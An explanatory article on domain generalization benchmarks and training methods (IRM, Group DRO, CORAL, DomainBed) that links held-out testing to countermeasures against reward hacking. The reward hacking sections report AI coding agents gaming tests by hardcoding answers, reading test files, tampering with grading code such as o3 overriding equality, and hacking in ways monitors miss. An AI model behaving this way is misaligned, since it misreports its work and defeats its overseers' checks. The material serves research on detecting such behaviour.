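# Domain generalization benchmarks, held-out tests and what they imply for methods against reward hacking

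## Domain generalization, reward hacking and the use of held-out tests

Domain generalization is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source it never saw. Reward hacking is a different problem, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task its developers intended. Researchers have proposed training methods to address both, and the usual evidence that a method works is a held-out test, which measures the model on material the researchers kept out of training. How much the test can show depends on how that material differs from the training data. New examples of a familiar kind are easy to collect but tend to make a method look better than it is, so a test on examples of an unfamiliar kind is more informative, though these are harder to find.

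### Domains and distribution shift

A domain is a set of examples collected under the same conditions, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. One dataset consists of 96-by-96-pixel images cut from microscope slides of lymph-node tissue, each labelled by whether it contains tumour. The slides come from five hospitals, and each hospital is a domain. Patients, staining and imaging all vary between hospitals, and staining probably varies most. A model trains on images from some of the hospitals and is then tested on images from a hospital whose images were not used in training.

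An ordinary model classified 93.2% of new images from the training hospitals correctly. This is its in-distribution accuracy, measured on fresh examples from the domains it trained on. On images from the new hospital, its accuracy was 70.3%, which is its out-of-distribution accuracy. Half of the images contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing when it moved to the new hospital. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between training and test in which kinds of example appear or how often they appear.

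Some of the 23-point gap may arise because the new hospital's slides are harder to read, in which case even a model trained on data from that hospital would do badly on them. Koh and colleagues give the example of photographs of wheat fields, where heads of wheat are harder to detect if the plants are close together, whichever fields the model was trained on. To check for this, they prefer to train a second model on a mixture that includes data from the test domain and score both models on the same test images. They did this for four of the ten datasets, and substantial gaps remained. For the tumour images, they report only the simpler comparison.

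A study of chest X-rays by John Zech and colleagues suggests one reason why accuracy falls even if a tumour looks much the same everywhere. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts how models meant to identify pneumonia learned to identify scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and then did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking. That stretches the term, since the models learned from labelled examples and received no reward. But the case does resemble reward hacking, because accuracy on the training scans was a proxy for the ability to diagnose, and the models learned a cue that improved the proxy rather than the ability.

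### Plain training and what it leaves out

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization, or plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, define it as choosing the model with the smallest average loss over the training examples:

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, pooled from all the training hospitals. The input *xᵢ* is the *i*-th image and *yᵢ* is its correct label. The model *f* is a function that turns an image into a prediction, so *f(xᵢ)* is its prediction for the *i*-th image. The loss *ℓ* is a number, never below zero, that measures how wrong a single prediction is. The formula averages the losses over all *n* examples, and "min" means that training looks for the *f* with the smallest average. "Risk" is the statistical term for the expected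 loss over the whole population of possible examples. It is "empirical" here because the average over a finite sample replaces that expectation.

The substitution is reasonable as long as new examples come from the same population as the sample. The formula doesn't cover other cases, and it doesn't include which hospital an example came from. If a certain shade of stain accompanies tumours in the training hospitals, a model can lower its average loss by relying on the shade, and nothing in the objective favours the shape of the cells instead. Domain generalization methods try to correct this, mostly by using the hospital labels. They assume, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz spell out, that some statistical regularity holds in both the training domains and the new one, since otherwise nothing the model learned would carry over. Plain training matched the best of these methods when Gulrajani and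 Lopez-Paz compared them under equal conditions, and Koh and colleagues found little or no gain from the methods on most of their datasets.

Domain generalization is easy to confuse with domain adaptation, but a good result means something different in each. In domain generalization, the model is tested on domains from which it has seen no data. In domain adaptation, researchers may train the model on unlabelled data from the test domain, such as images from a new hospital without diagnoses. A method that needs those images cannot help a hospital that has not yet sent any.

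Under subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the proportions change. Koh and colleagues write the training data as a mixture, $P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution of examples in domain *d* and $q_d$ is that domain's share of the mixture. Only the shares $q_d$ differ at test time, and the usual measure is performance on the worst group. In one of their datasets, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the groups are defined by the demographic identities that a comment mentions. An ordinary model scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on its worst group. Real problems can combine subpopulation shift with a shift to new domains, and a domain that is very rare in training falls between the two. This intermediate case matters for reward hacking because a way of cheating that appeared in a handful of training attempts is rare, which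 is a weaker condition than being new.

### Reward hacking in a coding task

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means scoring highly without doing the task as intended. In programming tasks, the reward often depends on whether the program passes a set of automated tests, which is an easily measured substitute for whether the program is correct.

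*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) makes the difference easy to see. The researchers gave an AI agent 154 hard, contest-style programming problems. Each came in a folder with the problem statement, an empty solution file, a file of test cases with their answers, and the script that runs the tests. The agent could read and edit all four files. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten, and did not tell the agent about them.

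Suppose the problem is to find the shortest route through a network, and the visible test file lists twenty networks with their answers. A program can open that file, look up the network it is given, and print the stored answer. It passes all twenty visible tests without computing any routes, but fails on a network that isn't in the file.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking exactly. It uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it computes two rewards for every attempt. The proxy reward is 1 if the test script reports a pass, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is correct. Training uses only the proxy reward. An attempt is a reward hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The puzzle is simple enough to check the true reward exactly, which is rarely possible for real software.

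Held-back test cases are an obvious but rough way to detect reward hacking in real software. Gabor and colleagues looked at 14 submissions, from three commercial coding agents, that passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-back test. Human reviewers classified seven as reward hacks, three as heuristics (shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the general problem), and four as honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The held-back tests also missed some heuristics. On three occasions, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote one that passed them because the test cases covered the problem poorly. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 larger programming tasks, also separates visible from held-back tests. It found that visible scores substantially overstated how well programs met their specifications, more often because features failed to work together than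 because of deliberate exploits.

A hack also doesn't have to succeed. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 attempts at contest problems by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty attempts contained a hacking pattern, nearly always memorized sample answers written into the code, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. A count of undeserved passes would have missed almost all of them. The hack rate, the share of attempts in which the model uses an exploit, is therefore separate from the score.

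People commonly use the term "reward hacking" more loosely than the definition. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, applies it to any cheating on a task. A model receives no reward for its score on METR's evaluations, as the paper points out, so cheating on them is evidence of what earlier training rewarded.

### Exploit families and countermeasures

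An exploit family is a group of reward hacks that use the same weakness. Writing a program that looks up answers in the test file and editing the test script so that it always reports success belong to different families, because making the script read-only would prevent the edit but not the lookup.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts cheating by tool-using agents into six categories that can serve as families. Leakage means taking answers from material near the task that the agent was not supposed to use. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps, while solving the task honestly takes about eight. Tampering means changing the measurement code. METR caught o3 replacing the equality operator so that every comparison came out true. The other four categories are forging the output of skipped steps, exploiting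 a weak format check, tailoring the answer to the visible tests, and disrupting the grading. Other families exist outside programming, such as flattering the judge who awards the score.

These boundaries are partly a matter of choice. Gabor and colleagues put reading answers from the test file in the same category as typing them into the program. Under Thaman's scheme, reading them might well count as leakage and typing them in as tailoring to visible tests. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) mentions a coarser grouping into test-suite exploitation, degraded solution quality and manipulation of the execution environment. Because almost any exploit is new under a fine enough scheme, anyone who claims to have tested a method on a new exploit has to say which scheme makes it new.

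A countermeasure is a change to training intended to make a model hack its reward less. The most direct kind uses an automated monitor to flag suspected hacks during training and lowers the reward for them. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain that such penalties can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor does not detect. Their alternative lets the model learn from the flagged attempts but confines that learning to a designated set of parameters, which they remove after training. METR raises the same worry about any attempt to train away the hacks that people can recognize. If those hacks disappear, developers may know little more than that the monitor has stopped finding anything.

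### New tasks and new exploits

Methods against reward hacking have the same problem as the tumour classifier. Developers design a countermeasure for certain exploits, adjust it until those exploits become rare, and then report how rare they have become. Because the method is tuned and tested on familiar exploits, this result doesn't show how much of the gain would remain on unfamiliar ones.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026 the results ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The difference between those two models is surely real, but a rate of 0.8% on 25 scenarios does not show how often Astra would cheat on a scenario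 built around some other weakness. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post that peralice, who wrote it, calls very tentative, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating about 0% of the time in almost every environment of one unfinished benchmark. The same model cheated on a separate programming task with a flawed grader.

A case that a countermeasure has not met can involve a new task or a new exploit, and experiments often test the new task, which is the easier of the two. With a new task, the model might get an unfamiliar programming exercise but still be able to read the test file as before. With a new exploit, the weakness itself was absent when the countermeasure was trained and tuned. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) evaluates countermeasures on one set of coding problems, then uses two further sets to check that the models can still program. The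 further sets do not test the countermeasures against a new exploit. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them still looked for it, by searching the project's history for the official fix or scanning the disk for hidden tests. Looking for a leaked answer is not a new exploit, even though the problems were new.

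The experiment by Khalifa and colleagues changed both at once. One of their models had learned to cheat at the arithmetic puzzle almost entirely by overriding the test script. On a standard set of programming problems, it instead wrote values from the visible tests into its solutions. Hacks made up 3% of its solutions that passed the visible tests before any of this training, and 38% afterwards. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the model learned a disposition to exploit its reward, more than any one technique. If so, a countermeasure that suppresses a single technique could leave the disposition in place. Restraint may also generalize as cheating did, so that discouraging one exploit discourages others.

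To decide between those possibilities, we need an experiment that deliberately varies the exploit. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tests flattery, padded answers and the gaming of code tests. Its countermeasure transferred better between flattery and padding than between either of them and code. Transfer seems to depend on how similar the exploits are, much as a model's performance at a new hospital would depend on how similarly that hospital stains its slides to those in the training data.

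## Training methods meant to beat plain training

Most domain generalization methods use information about which domain each example came from, which plain training ignores. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains why this might help. Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels in photographs, and most of the cows stand on grass. A model that relies on the grass will misclassify a cow on a beach. But if 80% of the cows from one country stand on grass and 90% of those from another, that difference, which pooling the photographs would hide, suggests that grass is incidental. The animal's shape should predict the label equally well in both countries.

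Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included all five methods described here in their comparison. Some come from domain adaptation, so the versions they tested differ slightly from the originals.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small dataset in which the misleading cue, colour, is stronger than the reliable one, the digit's shape. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the labels of a random 25% of the images. Finally, they coloured images with label 1 red and images with label 0 green, but swapped the colours for 20% of the images in one training domain, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test domain.

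A classifier that recognizes every digit and ignores colour is right on 75% of the images in any domain, because the other 25% have flipped labels. A classifier that uses only colour is right whenever the colour matches the label.

| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The most accurate rule in training is to follow colour and ignore shape. The two cues disagree on about a third of the pooled training images, and colour is right in 65% of those cases, so using shape as well doesn't raise accuracy. Following colour scores 85% on average in training but 10% in the test domain. Better optimization or more data from the same two domains would not help plain training, because colour is the better predictor in those domains.

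### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimize

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group *g*. In domain generalization, each training domain is a group. The method assumes that the test data will be some mixture of the training groups. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it cannot exceed the worst of them.

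The assumption fails on Colored MNIST. Colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, and no mixture of them produces the test domain, where it is right 10% of the time. Even in the worse training domain, colour is right 80% of the time and shape only 75%, so minimizing the worst domain's loss still favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, minimizing the worst domain's loss amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the domains' losses. On Colored MNIST, colour predicts better than shape under every such weighting.

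The result would change if the groups were the four combinations of colour and label. A colour-only classifier gets every image wrong in two of those groups, red images with label 0 and green images with label 1. A shape-only classifier scores 75% in all four, so Group DRO would favour the shape-only classifier. Sagawa and colleagues defined their groups this way. One of their datasets has 4,795 training photographs of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds, and only 56 show a water bird on land. But researchers can define such groups only if they already know which cue is misleading.

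Group DRO also needs a network that cannot fit all of its training data. If the network fits every example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so Group DRO has little left to reduce in the worst one. In a test of recognizing blond hair in celebrity photographs, plain training and Group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues then penalized large weights heavily enough to prevent a perfect fit, and plain training scored 37.8% while Group DRO scored 86.7%. Group DRO also helped with the toxic comments in *WILDS*, where every test group occurs in training.

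### Matching features across domains

A network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer turns the features into a prediction. CORAL and domain-adversarial training both train the network to produce features with the same distribution in every domain. If the features of a tumour image contain no information about the hospital, a final layer that works for one hospital should work for another.

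CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss. In *Deep CORAL*, Sun and Saenko (2016) define it for two domains as

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2$$

Here *d* is the number of features. The covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$ record how much each feature varies within a domain and how each pair of features varies together. The double bars with the subscript *F* stand for the sum of squared differences between matching entries. Sun and Saenko designed the method for domain adaptation, so one of their two domains was the unlabelled test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested a version for domain generalization that also matches the features' means. A network can reduce the penalty to zero by mapping every image to the same point, so the classification loss has to keep the features informative.

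Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, measure the mismatch with a second classifier, which predicts the domain from the features. They seek a balance point of

$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d)=L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\,L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

where $L_y$ is the loss of the label classifier, $L_d$ is the loss of the domain classifier, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The three sets of parameters belong to the feature layers ($\theta_f$), the label classifier ($\theta_y$) and the domain classifier ($\theta_d$). Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower $L_d$, and adjusts the feature layers to lower $L_y$ while raising $L_d$. To do both at once, Ganin and colleagues reverse the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches the feature layers. CORAL compares only means and covariances, whereas a domain classifier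 can respond to any difference that it is flexible enough to represent.

Neither method removes colour from the features a model learns on Colored MNIST. About half of the images are red in every domain, so a feature that records only colour has the same distribution in all of them. The CORAL penalty for that feature is essentially zero, and a domain classifier given only that feature does no better than chance. The domains differ in how colour relates to the label, which neither method compares. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching the features separately for each label could solve this dataset in principle, since 80% of the images with label 1 are red in one training domain and 90% in the other. They add that this variant would fail if, for example, the mix of digits also changed between domains.

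Feature matching can also do harm. Suppose that half of the images from one hospital and 90% of those from another contain tumour. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, so do the classifier's predictions. A classifier that is perfect at the first hospital therefore labels half of the second hospital's images as tumour, and it can be right on at most 60% of them. Arjovsky and colleagues use these proportions in an abstract example (they print the limit as 20%, apparently by mistake) in which a classifier trained on the first domain alone would also have worked on the second. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove more generally that when the proportions of labels differ between two domains, a method that matches the features perfectly cannot have a small error in both.

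Equal label proportions are not enough either, as another example from Zhao and colleagues shows. In the training domain, the inputs are numbers spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the label is 1 above −½. In the new domain, they are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A simple rule, label 1 for anything between −½ and 1½, is right in both domains. Suppose the feature layer adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the new ones, so that both fill the range from 0 to 1. The distributions now match perfectly, but values above ½ have label 1 in the training domain and label 0 in the new one, and values below ½ have the reverse. Any classifier that uses these features is therefore wrong in one domain wherever it is right in the other, and its two error rates add up to 100%.

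This is consistent with the theory behind adversarial training. Apart from terms for sample size, the bound that Ganin and colleagues rely on limits the error in the new domain to the sum of three quantities: the training error, the distance between the two feature distributions, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. Matching the distributions reduces the distance, but in the example it also raises the combined error from 0 to 1. Measuring that combined error requires labels from the new domain.

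### Inter-domain Mixup

Mixup changes the training examples and leaves the loss alone. It blends two examples and their labels in the same random proportion, as *FIXED* (2022) sets out:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,\qquad \lambda\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and α controls how much the two examples are blended. As α approaches 0, nearly every λ is close to 0 or 1, and the method becomes plain training. The inter-domain version draws its two examples from different domains, as *Heterogeneous Domain Generalization via Domain Mixup* (2020) does with pairs of training domains. With λ = 0.7, a tumour image from one hospital and a healthy image from another become one blended image with the label 0.7.

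The method assumes that blending two inputs should blend their labels in the same proportion. This fails when the blend no longer resembles anything, or when it falls among examples of another class, which makes its label wrong. *FIXED* illustrates both cases. Blending also doesn't weaken a misleading cue. In Colored MNIST, a mixture of 70% of a red image and 30% of a green one usually has a label near 0.7, so colour predicts the label about as well as before.

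### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, does compare how features relate to labels. It splits the model into features Φ and a classifier *w* on top of them, and requires that the same *w* be the best possible classifier in each training domain separately:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

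Here $R^e$ is the expected loss in domain *e*, and $w\circ\Phi$ is the classifier applied to the features. The method assumes that some features have the same relation to the label in every domain, including the test domain, and that the training domains differ enough to expose the features that don't.

Colored MNIST satisfies both conditions. A red image has label 1 with probability 80% in one training domain and 90% in the other, so no single classifier that uses only colour gives the best probabilities in both. An image of a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 75% in both domains. If a classifier combines colour with shape, the best probabilities again differ between domains. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the problem to two binary inputs and prove that only two rules meet the constraint. One uses shape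 alone, and the other makes the same prediction for every image. The shape rule has the lower loss, so IRM selects it and gets 75% accuracy in every domain. Any two training domains with different colour percentages are enough for this result.

The exact problem contains one optimization inside another, which makes it hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a penalty instead:

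$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

In this version Φ outputs the prediction itself, and *w* is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient shows whether the loss in domain *e* would fall if every prediction were scaled slightly up or down. When it is zero in every domain, rescaling the predictions would not lower the loss in any of them.

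A short calculation shows how the penalty separates the two cues. Write the labels, colours and shapes as −1 or +1, and let the loss be half the squared error. A rule that predicts *c* times the colour has gradient $c^2-cm$, where *m* is the average product of colour and label, 0.6 in the first training domain and 0.8 in the second. With *c* = 0.7, the gradients are +0.07 and −0.07, because less confident predictions would lower the loss in the first domain and more confident ones would lower it in the second. Only *c* = 0 makes both gradients zero. For shape, *m* is 0.5 in both domains, so *c* = 0.5 gives a penalty of exactly zero. If λ is large, this outweighs colour's lower training loss, and Kamath and colleagues confirm that the limiting form of the penalty selects shape here. In the original experiment, IRM scored 66.9% in the test domain against 17.1% for plain training, but Kamath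 and colleagues note that IRM's settings were chosen with the help of test data.

### How many training domains IRM needs

Colored MNIST has one misleading cue, but photographs may have hundreds. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model that allows any number of them. Some features have a fixed relation to the label, while $d_e$ "environmental" features relate to it differently in each domain. Each feature follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label. The model assumes unlimited data from each of *E* training domains, so the result doesn't depend on small samples.

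When the observed image is a linear function of the features, IRM recovers the best invariant rule if the number of training domains, $E$, exceeds the number of environmental features, $d_e$. If $E\le d_e$ and the domains' means are linearly independent, some rule that relies on environmental features also meets IRM's constraint. That rule has a lower training loss than the invariant rule, so it does better on IRM's objective.

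In an invented example, images from two hospitals have two environmental features, stain shade and brightness, which vary independently with a variance of 1. At the first hospital, tumour images average 3 for shade and 1 for brightness, and healthy images average −3 and −1. At the second, the shade and brightness averages are swapped. Neither feature is equally informative at both hospitals, but their sum is. It averages 4 for tumour images and −4 for healthy ones at each hospital, with the same spread, so one classifier on the sum is optimal for both. A third hospital with tumour averages of 3 and −1 would show that this was a coincidence, because the sum would average only 2 there. With a hundred environmental features, ruling out every such combination would take more than a hundred hospitals.

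Few datasets could meet that condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental features than training domains. They also show that a rule that uses only environmental features can classify the training domains more accurately than the invariant rule, if those features predict the label strongly enough.

The IRM paper had already given its own sufficient condition for linear models, roughly $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently varied domains for *d* observed inputs and a representation of rank *r*. For images, where *d* is the number of pixel values, this means even more domains. Arjovsky and colleagues called the condition pessimistic and reported that two domains were often enough in their experiments. They also said they could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear models.

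For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features near the training domains and uses them everywhere else. It matches the best invariant rule on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, so its IRM penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different domain, it behaves like a predictor produced by plain training. Training domains that covered the whole range of possibilities would rule it out, but with such coverage plain training should do about as well as IRM. The construction proves that the IRM objective permits this predictor, but not that a network would learn it. Kamath and colleagues observe that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap.

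Their own counterexample needs no extra cues. They change the two-input version of Colored MNIST so that 10% of the labels are flipped and the colour is wrong for 20% of the images in one training domain and 25% in the other. This makes shape the better cue in both. When colour reverses, the loss is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for plain training and 0.38 for the limiting form of the penalty. All three rules classify the same images correctly and differ only in confidence. The penalty fails because it checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, and a rule can pass that check while still using colour. Adding more training domains with similar colour percentages does not change the result. The effect was milder in neural networks, where IRM and plain training had about the same loss.

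### Problems that resemble Colored MNIST

The IRM paper expects the method to help in fewer cases than its use as a general remedy suggests. Arjovsky and colleagues reason that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label is often the same across domains, so plain training has a good chance of learning it. They expect invariance to matter more when the label comes from another source, as when an X-ray is labeled with the result of a biopsy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar distinction among their seven datasets. Colored MNIST is the only one in which the domain affects the correct label for a given image. In the other six, the domain changes how the images look and probably nothing else.

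Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, call these two situations correlation shift and diversity shift. Their method for correlation shift first learns features that help identify the domain once the label is known, which in Colored MNIST means colour. It then pairs each training image with one that has similar features but the opposite label, so that colour stops predicting the label. The method reached 69.7% accuracy in the reversed domain without using test data to choose its settings, close to the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would score. Although the method works differently from IRM, this result supports the idea behind IRM that differences between training domains can reveal a misleading cue. However, a hospital with an unfamiliar stain is mostly a case of diversity shift, and success on Colored MNIST gives little reason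 to expect a gain there.

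## DomainBed: comparing the methods under equal conditions

Researchers in domain generalization have tested their methods on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing the training settings, so a higher score in a new paper may not come from a better method. To remove those differences, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed that runs every method under the same conditions. The first version of their results, from July 2020, covers nine methods, including plain training, and is based on 45,900 trained networks. The second, for the ICLR conference in 2021, covers fourteen methods and is based on 58,000.

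### How DomainBed tests a method

DomainBed has seven image datasets. Two are synthetic, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST. Rotated MNIST has six domains, with digits rotated by 0 to 75 degrees. PACS has seven kinds of object, depicted in art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Office-Home has 65 classes and four domains similar to those in PACS. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains camera-trap pictures of wild animals at four locations. DomainNet is by far the largest, with 586,575 images in six styles.

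For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hide one domain, train on the others and measure accuracy on the hidden one. They repeat this for every domain, which makes 31 test domains across the seven datasets. A method's score on a dataset is its average accuracy over that dataset's domains, and its overall score is the average of its seven dataset scores.

The outcome also depends on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts. These include settings common to all methods, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights, and settings specific to one method, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. For every method and every test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings and trained a network with each. They trained on 80% of the images from each training domain and used the other 20% to pick one of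 the 20 networks. DomainBed also offers two other selection rules, and the choice of rule changes the scores considerably.

The researchers then repeated the whole study twice, with new random choices each time. The first version compared nine methods on 31 test domains, with 20 settings for each combination of method and domain and three runs of each setting. These runs account for 16,740 of the 45,900 networks. Most of the rest were trained for a selection rule that requires training again with a second domain left out.

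On every dataset except the digits, all methods start from the same ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network already trained to classify the more than one million photographs in ImageNet. They also share the same data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and shifts the colours of the training images, and occasionally converts them to grey.

### Plain training against the published records

The first result compares plain training in DomainBed with the best accuracy that other researchers had published.

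| Dataset | Best published (2020 version) | Plain training (2020 version) | Best published (ICLR version) | Plain training (ICLR version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% |

In the 2020 version, plain training was ahead of the best published results on all four datasets, but in the ICLR version it was behind on PACS. Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), which during training discards the features the network relies on most, had reported 87.8% there, and two other published methods had also beaten plain training's 85.5%. Averaged over the four datasets, plain training was still ahead of the best published figures, but only by 81.9% to 81.6%.

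RSC is the only record holder in the table that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran themselves. In DomainBed it scored 85.2% on PACS, 2.6 points below its published figure and slightly below plain training. The original RSC experiments also used a ResNet-50, so the size of the network doesn't explain the drop. The cause might be the choice of settings or some detail of the implementation, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not establish which. They say their result does not refute earlier work, since a competing method might also improve with a stronger implementation.

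### Where the stronger baseline came from

In the first version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected four causes: a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more data. Researchers had usually built all six domains of Rotated MNIST from the same 1,000 digits, so the test digits had appeared in training at other angles. DomainBed instead divides the full set of 70,000 digits among the domains, which keeps the test digits out of training and provides more training data.

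The ICLR version measures the first two causes separately by rerunning plain training on the five non-digit datasets with and without each. Replacing ResNet-18, a smaller network that some earlier papers had used, with ResNet-50 raised average accuracy by 3.7 points. Augmentation raised it by 0.5 points, but its effect varied by dataset. With ResNet-50, augmentation raised accuracy on Terra Incognita from 41.5% to 46.1% and lowered it on Office-Home from 67.7% to 66.5%. The 0.5-point average may also understate the total benefit of augmentation, because the networks had already seen augmented images during ImageNet pretraining.

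The first result depended on the larger network. With ResNet-18 and augmentation, plain training reached 79.1% on PACS, 75.8% on VLCS and 60.0% on Office-Home, which is below the published record on all three. At least part of the improvement over earlier papers therefore came from the larger network.

Nobody isolated the effect of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried plain training on PACS with both 20 and 100 random hyperparameter settings, and it scored 85.5% with 20 and 85.2% with 100. Twenty settings therefore seem to be enough for plain training on that dataset, but the comparison doesn't measure how it would have done without tuning.

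### All methods under the same conditions

The second result is more informative about the methods, because every score comes from the same network, augmentations and search.

| Method | Average accuracy, 2020 version | Average accuracy, ICLR version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 66.6% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 67.5% |
| Inter-domain Mixup | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 66.1% |
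| IRM | 66.0% | 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 64.8% |

CORAL came first both times, but its largest lead over plain training was 0.9 points. Several methods did worse than plain training, especially on DomainNet, where Group DRO scored 33.3% and IRM 33.9%, compared with 40.9% for plain training.

In the ICLR results, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by leaving out one training domain at a time, CORAL averaged 65.0% and plain training 63.2%. This contradicts their summary that no method beat plain training by more than one point under any selection rule. Whether the gap exceeds one point also depends on which datasets are averaged. CORAL and plain training score the same on the two datasets of digits, which shrinks the average gap. On the other five, CORAL leads by 64.5% to 63.3% under the usual rule.

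CORAL may be slightly better than plain training on this kind of data. Its clearest lead is on Office-Home, where it scored 68.7% against 66.5%, each with a standard error of 0.3. The same table compares thirteen methods with plain training on seven datasets, so a few of the 91 gaps could be large by chance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use either plain training or CORAL.

Many methods finish close together on DomainBed because most of them add a term to the ordinary loss, and when the weight of that term is small enough, the method behaves like plain training. A search over many weights can therefore settle on something close to plain training whenever the extra term doesn't help. Two tuned methods can tie even if the extra term has a strong effect, including a harmful one, at other settings.

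### Why the search itself has to be repeated

Many machine-learning papers calculate error bars by choosing one combination of settings, training a model with those settings several times from different random starting weights, and measuring how much the scores vary. These error bars don't account for the luck involved in finding the settings.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher tries 20 random settings for each. Accuracy on familiar domains only roughly predicts accuracy on the hidden one, so one method may get a setting that happens to suit the hidden domain. If the researcher trains that setting three times, the three scores will probably be close together and all a little too high. The small error bar is correct for that setting, but it is a poor guide to what the method would achieve after another search.

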